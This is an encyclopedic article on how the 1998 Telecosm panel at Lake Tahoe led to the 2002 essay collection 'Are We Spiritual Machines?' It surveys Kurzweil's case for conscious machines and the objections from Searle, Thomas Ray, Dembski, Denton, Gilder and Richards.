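# Michael Denton, Ray Kurzweil and the origins of "Are We Spiritual Machines?"

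## How a conference panel in 1998 became a book in 2002

*Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong A.I.* is a collection of essays about whether a computer could be conscious. The Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, published it in 2002. Jay Richards, a philosopher and theologian at the Institute, edited it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil opens the book with the case for conscious machines. Four critics then argue against him: the philosopher John Searle, the biologists Michael Denton and Thomas Ray, and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski. Richards and the technology writer George Gilder add their own objections in the introduction, and Kurzweil replies to everyone. The book grew out of a panel at Gilder's technology conference in September 1998.

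Kurzweil, an engineer, invented the first reading machine for the blind and founded companies in speech recognition and music synthesis. In 1990 he published *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. In its successor, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he forecast that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades and that people would move their minds into them.

Strong AI, the view in dispute, holds that a suitably organised computation can have a mind and be conscious, not merely behave as if it were. The term's meaning has since changed, and Dembski, interviewed for Mind Matters' *Debunking the Hype of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), treated "strong AI" as the older name for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match and then exceed people. That definition concerns ability, and a machine might meet it without experiencing anything. The book's contributors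 argue about ability too, but its title comes from the question of consciousness.

Kurzweil uses "spiritual machine" to mean a future machine that is conscious, or that convinces people it is. Searle pointed out the difference in his review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He noted that Kurzweil explicitly uses "spiritual" to mean conscious, yet never claims to know that the machines will be conscious. Kurzweil predicts only that they will say they are and that people will come to believe them.

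Naturalism is the view that natural causes explain everything, with no transcendent mind behind them. Gilder and Richards call this view materialism and treat it as the deeper issue. Richards put the question to a reporter in *Kiss me, you human* (2001), an article about Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*: "is mind reducible to mechanism or to computation?" The Discovery Institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause best explains features of living things. Mainstream biologists reject it. Intelligent design bears on computers indirectly. In *The Primacy of the First Person* (July 2002), Dembski argued that Kurzweil's forecast rests partly on the premise that unguided evolution produced human minds, so any success for intelligent design would count against the forecast. Dembski also offered objections that do not depend on intelligent design.

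### The session at Lake Tahoe

Gilder had written speeches for Richard Nixon and made his name with *Wealth and Poverty*, a tract on supply-side economics from the first Reagan years. In the 1990s he turned to computer networks. He called the networked world the "Telecosm" and gave the same name to the yearly conference that Gilder Publishing ran with Forbes. Mark Stahlman, a hostile critic from New York's new-media industry, wrote that the 1997 conference would be held in Palm Springs, by invitation only, at $3,800 a person. Farber (1997) circulated his article as *The Telecosm's Last Dream*. The 1998 conference met at Lake Tahoe.

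Gilder was also the link to the Discovery Institute. The organisers of COSM, his present-day conference, call him a cofounder of the Institute, and DePauw University's *George Gilder* (1999) says he was a senior fellow there when he lectured at an Indiana college in April 1999. Writing in 1997, Stahlman described the Institute as a "cyberlibertarian" think tank for which Gilder had developed the telecosm idea, and did not mention its interest in biology. The closing session of the 1998 conference brought together the Institute's interests in technology and biology. The session was about *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which was still some months from publication. Kurzweil gave a talk, and a panel discussion followed.

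Gilder and Richards write in the book's introduction that the Discovery Institute helped arrange the panel, that Denton and Dembski were Fellows of the Institute, and that all the invited respondents were critics of strong AI. The line-up is therefore no evidence of how opinion among scientists or philosophers divided at the time. The respondents differed more on naturalism. Searle, for example, calls the brain a biological machine and sees no objection in principle to building an artificial one that is conscious. He denies only that running a program would be enough to produce consciousness.

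The panel's membership is slightly uncertain. The introduction lists Dembski among the critics who faced Kurzweil, but Dembski remembers moderating the discussion. He wrote this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article for Mind Matters, a news site that the Institute publishes, and named only Searle, Thomas Ray and Denton as respondents. He recalled that Searle brought up his Chinese Room, the thought experiment in which a person follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese, and that Denton spoke about how rich individual neurons are and how poorly anyone could model them on a computer. In a companion piece, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Dembski placed the event at the Telecosm conference in the fall of 1998. He remembered that Sammy Sosa and Mark McGwire were then chasing each other for the home-run lead, which fits September of that year. He again mentioned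 moderating a session with Kurzweil in the 2024 interview.

No programme or recording has surfaced that would settle the point. Gilder and Richards wrote within four years of the event and Dembski more than twenty years after it, but people seldom misremember having chaired a session. Dembski's version also fits his statement that he wrote his critique of Kurzweil in response to the discussion, as a moderator who had kept his own views back might well do. The two accounts are compatible if he moderated and also raised objections of his own. Most likely, Dembski chaired the panel with Searle, Ray and Denton as the formal respondents, and the introduction groups him with the critics because he had become one in print by the time the book appeared.

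### The conversation in the bar

The best-known consequence of the session was an essay by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy also spoke at the conference, but he missed both Kurzweil's talk and the panel. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that he was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over and the two panellists resumed their discussion. Kurzweil said that technology would improve ever faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because the robots could not be conscious.

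Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, and it unsettled him to hear an inventor he respected describe it as a prospect for the near future. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described a society so dependent on its machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Readers learned only on the next page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had seriously injured a friend of Joy's with one of his bombs. Joy began showing the passage to people he knew and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written it.

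Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" was the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products can copy themselves, and because small groups or even individuals could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed "relinquishment," in which researchers would give up the most dangerous lines of work.

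Kurzweil's recollections match Joy's on the main facts. In *The 21st Century* (2001), a talk he gave in November 2000, Kurzweil placed the conversation in a bar at Lake Tahoe with Searle present. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a printed panel discussion, he said that Joy's article came out about eight months after they met, but the interval was about nineteen months. He rejected relinquishment as unfeasible and "basically totalitarian", but he did not reject the forecast on which Joy had built, and he often found himself defending Joy on panels where others attacked it. He had expected his exchanges with Searle to cause the greater controversy, and he admitted some surprise that fewer people cared about consciousness.

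### From panel to book

The book took up the argument that the public had passed over. At least two of its critical chapters had already been published, so it is far from a transcript of what the panellists said at Lake Tahoe.

Searle's chapter began as his review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, "I Married a Computer", which came out on 8 April 1999. Kurzweil protested that Searle had attacked a caricature, and on 20 May The New York Review of Books printed his letter with Searle's rejoinder. In the letter, Kurzweil referred readers to a longer answer on his company's website, which was probably the basis of his reply to Searle in the book.

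Dembski's chapter came from a longer essay, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, which appeared in the religious journal First Things in October 1999 and shares its title with the book. The essay criticized both Kurzweil and the Christian philosopher Nancey Murphy, whom Dembski accused of accepting a materialist account of the mind. For the book he supplied what he later called a "stripped down version". He had written for readers who mostly opposed materialism already, which partly explains why the chapter can seem thin. After seeing Kurzweil's reply, he conceded that a more thorough and technical analysis would have served him better.

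Richards assembled and edited these pieces and wrote the introduction with Gilder. *Kiss me, you human* calls him "co-editor" in June 2001, though a year later he was appearing in public simply as the editor. The most consequential editorial decision was to give Kurzweil a separate reply to each critic, including one to Gilder and Richards. Every invited respondent opposed him, so a single closing statement would have had to answer them all at once. The arrangement gave him about half of the chapters and the last word in every exchange. The drawback is that no critic answers his replies within the book.

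| Place in the book | Author | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Gilder and Richards | "Are We Spiritual Machines? The Beginning of a Debate" |
| 1 | Kurzweil | "The Evolution of Mind in the Twenty-First Century" |
| 2 | Searle | "I Married a Computer" |
| 3 | Denton | "Organism and Machine: The Flawed Analogy" |
| 4 | Ray | "Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy" |
| 5 | Dembski | "Kurzweil's Impoverished Spirituality" |
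| 6–10 | Kurzweil | Separate replies to his critics, beginning with "Locked in His Chinese Room: Response to John Searle" |

Catalogues and articles disagree about when the book came out. It was planned for 2001. In *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*, a mailing-list post of 12 July that year, Angelica (2001) wrote that Kurzweil had finished his response to Searle and that the book would appear shortly. Two weeks later, in *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) gave the publication year as 2001 and promised to post the entire text on his own site, KurzweilAI.net. The book was then delayed. A bookseller listed it for March 2002, but it came out in print and free online on 18 June 2002.

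Some sources still date the book to 2001, the year it was planned for. A bioethics bibliography lists it as Discovery Institute Press' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2001). The notes to *Jay Richards at COSM Talks Kurzweil and Strong AI* (2019), an episode of the Discovery Institute podcast ID the Future, place the book eighteen years in the past, which also points to 2001. The same notes wrongly trace the book to the first Telecosm conference, but Gilder and Forbes had already held one in Palm Springs in 1997.

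### The chat of 2002 and the COSM conferences

On 19 July 2002, a month after the book was published, the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design (ISCID), a group sympathetic to intelligent design, held an online discussion of it. Kurzweil's site posted the transcript five days later as ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002). The moderator introduced Kurzweil, Richards and Dembski as the guest speakers and did not mention Denton in the introductions. Thomas Ray was asleep in Kyoto and had sent written comments in advance.

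Members of the public typed in questions, and Kurzweil answered most of them, so the moderator had to ask whether anyone had a question for the other guests. Richards tried to move the discussion from consciousness to free choice, which he thought no machine governed by algorithms could have. Dembski posted his fuller answer separately. In it he cites Denton once, using Denton's account of how proteins fold as an example of a system whose properties nobody can reduce to neat modules.

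Gilder's conferences have continued under the name COSM, whose organisers have announced speakers for 2026. PR Newswire's *Peter Thiel, Steve Forbes to Headline COSM Technology Summit* advertised both Gilder and Kurzweil for the 2019 meeting near Seattle. Kurzweil's session there followed much the same format as the one at Lake Tahoe twenty-one years earlier. He spoke, and then a panel that included Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised doubts about his forecasts, according to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* (2019).

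Richards was there too, and talked about Telecosm and the book on the Institute's podcast. In the excerpts printed in Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* (2019), he agrees with Kurzweil that tools change the people who use them. He calls Kurzweil's picture of cosmic evolution "arresting" but does not accept it. He gives much the same reasons as in the 2002 chat, arguing that people know directly that they choose freely, and that machines will not replace them "because they're not what we are".

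## Kurzweil's case and the objections of the other contributors

Kurzweil's case for conscious machines has four steps:

1. The computing power that a given sum of money buys grows exponentially and will soon match the power of a human brain.
2. Human-level intelligence needs that power, but it also needs the right methods.
3. Engineers will find the methods by reverse engineering the brain, which means studying it closely enough to rebuild its workings in other materials.
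4. The resulting machines will say that they are conscious, and people will believe them.

Kurzweil relied on the record of the computer industry for the first step. Searle's review in The New York Review of Books quotes Kurzweil's count of about thirty-two doublings in speed and capacity since the 1940s, an increase by a factor of about four billion. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, to reach the limits of silicon around 2020, after which another technology would take over. In the 2002 ISCID chat, he said that chips were already the fifth technology to sustain exponential growth and that three-dimensional circuits would come next.

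Kurzweil expected individual computers to match the brain's raw speed by about 2020. Talbott (1999), in *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, reports his forecast that in 2029 $1,000 would buy the capacity of a thousand brains and most people would accept computers' claims to be conscious. If the machine of 2020 also cost about $1,000, capacity would have to double ten times in nine years, or once every eleven months. Searle puts the usual pace of Moore's Law at one doubling every two years. Kurzweil's forecast therefore requires growth to speed up, which he predicts in his "Law of Accelerating Returns".

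The methods matter because, in Kurzweil's view, brains work by recognising patterns rather than by following long chains of rules. He told the ISCID audience that a connection between neurons takes about five milliseconds to reset, which is too slow for much step-by-step reasoning in real time. The brain compensates by using some hundred trillion connections more or less at once. He also thought its basic design was small enough to work out. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 24 million, and half of those describe the brain. The rest of the brain's detail comes from partly random wiring and a lifetime of learning. The estimate limits how much there is to discover, but even a short specification can take a very long time to decipher.

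Kurzweil called the last step "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one", because it concerns what people will believe. He argued that no one can objectively measure another being's experience. People with cochlear implants already have machine parts in their nervous systems, and nobody considers them less human for it. He saw no clear line between such implants and a fully artificial brain.

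Whether a copy was conscious or only seemed conscious would matter a great deal to anyone who planned to live on as software, with backups in case of accidents.

### Searle on symbols and meaning

Searle grants Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power for the sake of argument but says that they have no bearing on consciousness. He relies on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he first described in 1980. A man in a room receives questions in Chinese and follows a computer program to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that if running the program does not give the man understanding, it cannot give a computer understanding either.

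In his review for The New York Review of Books, Searle adapted the argument to chess, because Kurzweil had written about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and followed the possible moves about twelve levels deep. It scored each final position on some 8,000 factors, then chose the move that led to the highest score. In Searle's version, a man in a "Chess Room" could do the same with a rule book and meaningless symbols, and would win games without knowing that he was playing chess.

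Searle thinks Kurzweil confuses simulating a thing with duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza, and he thinks a simulation of the brain would not be conscious either. He says a machine that printed "I am conscious" would not change this, since he could already program his own computer to print that. Kurzweil had pointed to neural nets, which imitate some features of the brain. Searle answers that an ordinary symbol-handling computer can carry out any computation a neural net can.

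Searle thinks Kurzweil's mistake lies in the idea of computation itself. He argues that computation depends on observers, as money does. A piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one, whereas mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them. A calculator contains only changing voltages, which count as adding two and two because its users read them that way. Kurzweil assumes that people mainly compute, but Searle thinks they do very little computing in the literal sense.

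Searle does not limit consciousness to living tissue. He admits that he cannot prove a computer is not conscious, any more than he can prove it of his chair, and he thinks an artificial brain could be conscious if it had the real brain's power to cause consciousness. He answers the argument from implants in the same way. Replacing neurons with devices that do the same work might preserve a mind, but in that case the hardware matters, and Kurzweil has given up his claim that "we will be software, not hardware".

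Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man in the room is only the central processing unit, a small part of the system. The whole system understands, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Kurzweil also rejected the choice between simulation and duplication, and proposed a third category, "functionally equivalent re-creation". A well-designed artificial stomach could actually digest a pizza, and he had the same kind of re-creation in mind for the brain.

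Searle's rejoinder appeared with the letter in May 1999. He objected that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous, since it could describe a machine that behaves as if it were conscious or one that has conscious states. A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person but doesn't have the thoughts a person has while doing the sum. In response to the systems reply, Searle argued that the man in the Chinese Room fails to understand because nothing in the rules takes him from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole computer has no way to connect them either.

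Searle is right about the phrase. An artificial stomach digests pizza because it breaks food down chemically, so it is a duplicate in his sense and does not show that a program could do the same. The argument about the Chinese Room is harder to settle. A whole can have abilities that its parts lack, so the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the system understands nothing. Searle needs the further premise that handling symbols can never by itself produce meaning, which the Chinese Room illustrates but does not prove.

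The comparison with digestion has a similar limit. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but a simulated calculator gives correct sums and is, for most purposes, a calculator. Searle would say that it counts as adding only because its users interpret it that way. He and Kurzweil disagree about whether consciousness is more like digestion or arithmetic, and neither offered evidence that would decide it.

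### Ray on copying the brain

Thomas Ray is a zoologist who built Tierra, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. He agrees with Kurzweil that consciousness arises from matter, and he expects computers to match the brain's raw power, but he objects to the plan of reaching intelligence by copying people. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray blames this plan on the influence of the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if nobody can tell it from a person in typed conversation. He compares the plan to early cinema, when film-makers set a camera in front of a stage and filmed a play.

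Kurzweil had written of copying a brain "connection by connection, synapse by synapse, neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter". Thomas Ray asks how anyone could copy a molecule of serotonin into silicon. The brain is a chemical organ, whose signals range from tiny packets delivered at a single synapse to hormones spread through the blood. A metal replica would be an intricate sculpture that did nothing a brain does. To make it work, engineers would have to find out what each part does and invent something in the new material that does the same.

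That would take a deep understanding of the brain. Ray points out that Kurzweil says both that copying makes full understanding unnecessary and that engineers must understand the important mechanisms. Kurzweil hopes to simplify the task by leaving out the structures that only keep a neuron alive. Ray doubts that anyone can separate these from the structures that handle information. A neuron's membrane, for example, both holds the cell together and carries its signals.

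Thomas Ray's alternative starts from a thought experiment. In a world of metal robots that have never heard of carbon-based life, one robot brings in a flask of water, methane, ammonia and hydrogen and asks whether they could build a computer from it. The engineers might think of molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons, or of bodies with limbs and a digestive system. Ray believes that people are just as badly placed to guess what intelligence in a computer should look like. He proposes letting it evolve in "wildlife reserves" of self-copying programs that would run on the spare capacity of networked computers. Any intelligence that emerged would be alien to ours and would complement it.

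Thomas Ray did not promise that one would emerge. Writing good software does not get easier at the pace of Moore's Law, and the largest programs of the time, at tens of millions of lines, were already close to unmanageable. Digital evolution had so far produced only organisms of at most several thousand bits. Its potential might be ten orders of magnitude below that of evolution in nature, though Ray saw no evidence either way.

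Kurzweil generally answers such doubts by arguing that engineers can separate what a biological part does from what it is made of. He told one questioner in the ISCID chat that nothing in biological systems rules out a nonbiological version. This answers the serotonin example, because an engineer who knows what a molecule does need not reproduce it, but it doesn't address Ray's point that the necessary understanding may be a long way off.

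Thomas Ray concedes that Kurzweil would probably be content with any route to machine intelligence, human-like or not. But an alien intelligence would weaken the last step of Kurzweil's case. Kurzweil expected people to accept machines as conscious partly because some of them would be modelled on humans and might resemble us more than animals do. People would have less reason to accept a mind as conscious if it had evolved in spare computer time and resembled nothing they knew.

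### Dembski on history and the first person

Searle and Thomas Ray both argue from within naturalism, while Dembski rejects it. In his 1999 essay, Dembski contrasts two kinds of materialist. Older materialists such as Freud and Marx regarded the hope of transcendence as a delusion and accepted the consequences. "Tender-minded materialists" also believe that only matter exists, but they want the benefits of religion. His main example is Kurzweil, who offers immortality through software.

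Dembski defines a machine as a system of parts whose motions and changes account for it completely, a definition that covers organisms as well as artefacts. He argues that swapping a part for an identical one would therefore not alter the machine, so its past makes no difference to what it is now. He imagines an axe murderer whose brain, just before his death, accidentally takes on the state of Mother Teresa's. If people are machines, the man's character depends only on his present state, and his crimes have no bearing on it. In the Christian tradition, spiritual growth is a long struggle that depends on perseverance and grace, and a sudden repair is a poor substitute. A machine also could not commune with God, because once God acted on it, its parts would no longer account for it completely, and so any spirituality it had would be "impoverished".

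The argument about history is weak. A perfect forgery of a painting is physically identical to the original, but it is still a forgery because someone else painted it. So purely physical things can have different histories even when their present states are the same, and a materialist can hold the murderer responsible for what he did. The argument about God will persuade only readers who already believe that such communion takes place.

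Dembski also offers evidence that does not depend on religion. Brain scans may show activity that goes with anger, but to explain why one person takes a remark as an insult and another as a joke, scientists have to refer to what the remark means. He adds that computers lack common sense. In his example, a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, and the bartender pulls a gun and shouts at him to leave. The man says thank you and goes. People can work out that the man had hiccups and that the fright cured them. Dembski said in 1999 that computers "haven't a clue", and called the difficulty of finding the right context the frame problem.

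Kurzweil partly agreed. Asked about the frame problem in the ISCID chat, he said that programs built from hand-written rules would never reach the subtlety of human intelligence, and that researchers needed to apply pattern recognition to language instead. In his reply in the book, he criticised Dembski for treating machines as simple, predictable assemblies of modules. Dembski protested that he had meant that materialism is predictable in the kinds of answer it allows. Kurzweil ended by joking that if Dembski's "intelligence-enhancing extra-material stuff" existed, he would like to know where to get some.

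Dembski replied in July 2002 that Kurzweil already had what he wanted, because the "I" who wanted it was the thing in question. Kurzweil had written that we never touch matter directly but do experience the patterns in it. Dembski asked who "we" are. He argued that if a mind is itself a pattern, then patterns are interpreting other patterns and the person has disappeared. He compared the brain to a book, which informs nobody until someone reads it. He thought even a perfect match between brain states and computer states would prove little, just as matching spoken words to written ones does not explain how either gets its meaning.

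He asked Kurzweil in the ISCID chat what in a computation could ground the first person. Kurzweil replied that a human being has a coherent, though imperfect, organisation and is more than a loose association of processes. This describes the unity of a person but does not explain why experience should accompany the organisation. Dembski does not explain it either. He treats intelligence as a basic fact that needs no further explanation, and his comparison with a book only raises the same question about the reader instead of the brain.

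Dembski's other objections in 2002 were more technical. Kurzweil hoped to find some of the brain's methods with genetic algorithms, programs that improve designs by repeated variation, recombination and selection. Dembski pointed out that such a program needs a measure of success, and that people have to build their own knowledge of the problem into it. He also doubted that counting neurons and connections captures the brain's complexity, since each connection may have many chemical states. These objections are reasons to expect difficulty and delay, but they do not show that the project is impossible. Dembski went further in Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003), where he called Kurzweil's forecast "a pipe dream".

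### Gilder and Richards on naturalism and free choice

Gilder and Richards argue in their introduction that the debate depends on a usually unstated assumption of naturalism. If nature is all there is, then a physical process has already produced minds once, and it is hard to see why engineers could not do it again. But a naturalist can still reject strong AI, as Searle does.

They criticize Bill Joy more harshly, because they consider his call for relinquishment worse than Kurzweil's optimism. Like Kurzweil, they oppose relinquishment.

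In the ISCID chat, Richards based his own case on free choice. He said that people know directly that they sometimes choose between alternatives and could have chosen otherwise, and that adding randomness to a computer's algorithms would not give it that ability. One participant objected that if the universe is deterministic, humans have no such freedom either. Richards replied that he was more certain of his freedom than he could be of any theory that denied it.

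Kurzweil agreed that his own free will was apparent to him, but said that it was apparent only to him and that no test could distinguish him from a very accurate simulation. Richards suggested that people may recognise free agents by an intuition they cannot put into rules. Kurzweil answered that any such intuition takes place in the brain and body, which engineers can study like anything else.

Richards's argument has a gap, because the feeling of choosing freely does not show whether something unnoticed determined the choice. He also left more room for intelligent machines than his opposition to strong AI would suggest. He said that if there were good reasons to think a machine was exercising freedom, he would accept that it was really intelligent and conclude that something more than determinism and randomness was at work in it.

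Kurzweil answers the charge that he reduces everything to matter by arguing that patterns are more important than the material that carries them. The web post *ray kurzweil is evidence for* (2014) quotes his argument that notes are only sounds until someone arranges them into music, and that a pile of components becomes technology once someone orders it in the right way. He adds that the matter in a human body is constantly replaced, so "it is the transcendent power of our patterns that persists". Kurzweil thus applies the word "transcendence" to things within nature, while Dembski and the editors use it for a mind beyond nature.

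Richards later added a religious argument. In remarks published by Mind Matters (2019), he said that every technology so far exists because people applied their ingenuity to the material world. He thought Christianity explains this better than Kurzweil does, since it holds that people are both material and spiritual, and can make new things because a creative God made them in his image.

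## Denton's argument that organisms are not machines, and Kurzweil's reply

Michael Denton, then a biologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, opens his chapter with a concession to Kurzweil. If organisms are like machines in every important respect, he grants, there is no serious ground for doubting that people will build spiritual machines. A human being would already be a conscious machine, and engineers would only have to make another one out of different materials. Denton therefore spends most of "Organism and Machine: The Flawed Analogy" on cells and proteins rather than computers. His argument runs as follows:

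1. If organisms are like machines in every important respect, nobody has serious grounds for doubting that spiritual machines are possible.
2. Organisms have powers that no machine has. They copy themselves, change their form, regenerate and assemble themselves.
3. The parts of an organism shape one another and lose their form outside the whole, while the parts of a machine keep theirs.
4. Engineers therefore cannot design an organism as they design a machine, by specifying independent parts and fitting them together.
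5. Organisms and machines are thus different kinds of thing, and the likeness behind Kurzweil's forecast does not hold.
6. Future computers will be "wonderfully fast calculators" without conscious self-reflection.

Denton attacks mechanism, the view that an organism's parts and their arrangement explain it fully, as they would a watch. He complains, in a passage that Kurzweil (2005) reprints in *The Singularity Is Near*, that almost all professional biologists hold this view and expect to describe an organism completely "by characterizing its parts in isolation". Denton himself holds a form of vitalism, the view that living things have properties that no mechanical account of their parts can explain.

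Denton calls organic forms "genuinely emergent realities", meaning that the whole has properties its parts lack on their own. His argument does not depend on the immaterial life force that the word "vitalism" usually suggests, such as the one the embryologist Hans Driesch believed in a century ago. Many biologists of the early twentieth century held a view similar to Denton's, under the names "holism" and "organicism", and regarded the organism's wholeness as a natural phenomenon.

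### The powers of living things

Denton says that no machine does anything comparable to the way organisms build themselves. A bacterium can make a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals in under an hour. An embryo's cells turn into nerve, muscle and blood while the embryo stays alive. Proteins fold and the cell's larger structures assemble without a builder outside the cell.

Denton's most vivid example is Stentor, a trumpet-shaped pond organism that is unusually large for a single cell. When an experimenter cuts a Stentor into pieces, the pieces reorganise themselves into small Stentors with normal proportions. Denton asks the reader to imagine cutting a jumbo jet into random fragments, each of which then turns itself into a small but complete jumbo jet.

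Fragments as small as one sixty-fourth of the original cell can regenerate in this way, but only if they contain part of the nucleus. Stentor's main nucleus resembles a string of beads and holds about 50,000 copies of the genome, which means that many fragments get a complete copy. A fairer comparison would be a jet with complete plans and a working factory in every section. Nobody could build that either, but Stentor's ability to regenerate depends partly on a structure that biologists can identify and remove, and to that extent its parts do explain the ability.

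A list of abilities that machines lack can go out of date as machines improve, so Denton needs a reason to think that the gap between organisms and machines is permanent, and he finds one in Kant.

### Reciprocal formation

Denton distinguishes organisms by reciprocal formation, meaning that their parts shape one another and lose their form outside the whole. The idea comes from Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), in which Kant says the parts of an organism must be "reciprocally cause and effect of each other's form". His example is a tree, which produces its leaves but also depends on them, and dies if they are repeatedly stripped off. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it, and the watch cannot replace a lost part or repair itself.

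The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that Kant sets two conditions. The parts must be there for the sake of the whole, and they must produce and maintain one another. The watch and the tree both meet the first condition, but only the tree meets the second.

Denton applies the idea to molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long. The chain folds into a compact shape, and the protein's function usually depends on that shape. Folding brings together amino acids that are far apart on the chain, and the forces among them hold the structure together.

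A cog keeps its shape when it is taken out of a watch, but a fragment cut out of a protein generally loses its shape because the neighbouring parts that held it in place are gone. The rest of the protein may lose its shape too, since the fragment was helping to hold it together. Nobody can make a protein the way an engineer can make a watch, by shaping the pieces separately and then joining them.

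The same dependence appears on a larger scale in the ribosome, the particle on which a cell makes its proteins. It consists of dozens of proteins packed around strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Some of these proteins take their final shape only in contact with the RNA, and the RNA needs the proteins to fold properly. Ribosomes make the cell's proteins, including those of new ribosomes, and depend on other proteins for energy and raw materials.

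The cell fits Kant's definition better than the protein does. The parts of a cell produce one another, whereas a ribosome makes the protein chain, and its segments then merely shape one another. Many large proteins also contain domains, stretches of the chain that fold by themselves, and biochemists often cut one out and study it alone. Such a domain behaves more like a cog than Denton's argument allows.

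Denton concludes that engineers of new organic forms must design "from the top down", because "the entire undivided unity must be specified together". Yet cells specify proteins piece by piece. A gene gives the order of the amino acids, the ribosome joins them in that order, and the forces among them fold the chain. An engineer would have to find a sequence that folds into a useful shape, when changing one amino acid may affect the whole protein. That is a very hard problem of prediction and search, but reciprocal formation does not make it insoluble.

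Kant was more cautious than Denton. He wrote that an organised being is "not a mere machine" and that no human being could hope to explain even a blade of grass by mechanical causes alone. But he attributed this limit to the human mind, and allowed that a higher understanding might find a mechanical explanation. He also said that nobody had shown that organisms could not be produced mechanically. For Kant, the idea of a natural purpose serves to guide research, not to establish what organisms ultimately are. Denton adopts Kant's description of organisms but turns it into a claim about "fundamental" realities, which Kant's argument does not support.

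Scholars also disagree about whether the mutual dependence of parts was Kant's reason for thinking that mechanical explanation fails. Hannah Ginsborg, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it was not, since a clock needs an explanation in terms of purposes just as much as an animal does.

Denton also made claims that later work could make outdated. For example, he wrote that nobody had yet designed a new functional protein of even 100 amino acids, let alone a virus.

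Denton also said that no artefact shows reciprocal formation. This is harder to test, because if engineers built a living cell from chemicals, he could say they had made an organism, not a machine. His forecast about computers is partly testable. Observers can judge whether computers do more than calculate, but Kurzweil himself held that no objective test can detect consciousness.

### Kurzweil's reply

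Kurzweil shares Denton's admiration for living things and agrees that biology works by "a profound set of principles". He replies that machines can use the same principles, and that some already do. By "machine" he means anything that derives from human design, while Denton means something whose parts are independent of the whole. So if engineers built a device that showed reciprocal formation, Kurzweil would count it as a machine and Denton could refuse to. They also disagree about whether engineers could ever build such a device.

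Kurzweil first argues that holism is a matter of degree. Organisms have parts with recognisable functions, from molecules up to organs, and many machines have parts whose designs depend closely on one another. By 2005 he could add that researchers had modelled several dozen regions of the brain, which they could hardly have done if every part affected every other part equally. The protein domains also support him. This is a good answer to a strict division between organisms and machines, but it leaves open how far engineers can move machines along the scale.

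Kurzweil's main example of a holistic method is the genetic algorithm, which makes many small changes throughout the design and keeps those that improve the overall result, rather than finishing one component before starting the next. In 2002 he cited a jet engine designed with such a program. He said the results fit Denton's own description of proteins, including "the apparent illogic of the design" and the lack of obvious modules.

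Kurzweil has answered Denton's claim about how people design things, but not his claim about the things they make. The jet engine shows that engineers are not limited to designing one independent part at a time. It is not an example of reciprocal formation, though, because a blade taken out of the engine is still a blade, however closely its design depended on the designs of the other parts.

Dembski raised a different doubt in July 2002. He agreed that evolutionary methods had produced new aircraft wings and crooked wire antennas, but said he had not seen them invent a complex device that works only when all its components are in place.

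Kurzweil cited software viruses to counter the claim that no machine copies itself. A software virus relies on a computer it did not build, but that alone does not disqualify the example, since a biological virus relies on a cell in much the same way. But a bacterium also makes the equipment that copies it, which no software virus does. Kurzweil's example therefore matches only the simplest kind of biological replication, not the kind that impressed Denton.

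Kurzweil also saw no need for vitalism to explain emergence. He thought new properties arise from the way parts are organised, and he knew of nothing that confines them to natural systems. Dembski, who disagreed with Kurzweil about most other things, accepted that folding proteins show such emergence but denied that mind arises in the same way. Denton could therefore be right about proteins without having shown anything about minds.

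According to Kurzweil, Denton acknowledged in a private conversation that scientists would eventually solve the protein folding problem, and guessed that it would take about a decade. Kurzweil's word is the only evidence for this, and the book gave Denton no chance to respond. If the report is accurate, Denton did not think that the holism of proteins made their shapes impossible to calculate. He could still maintain that proteins show reciprocal formation, because a fragment would lose its shape whether or not anyone could predict the shape of the whole.

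Finally, Kurzweil treated intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. Even if a machine that used the brain's methods matched human abilities, people could still disagree about whether it had any experiences. In his phrase about "wonderfully fast calculators", Denton makes predictions about both ability and consciousness, and evidence against the first prediction would not refute the second.

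### The version of 2005

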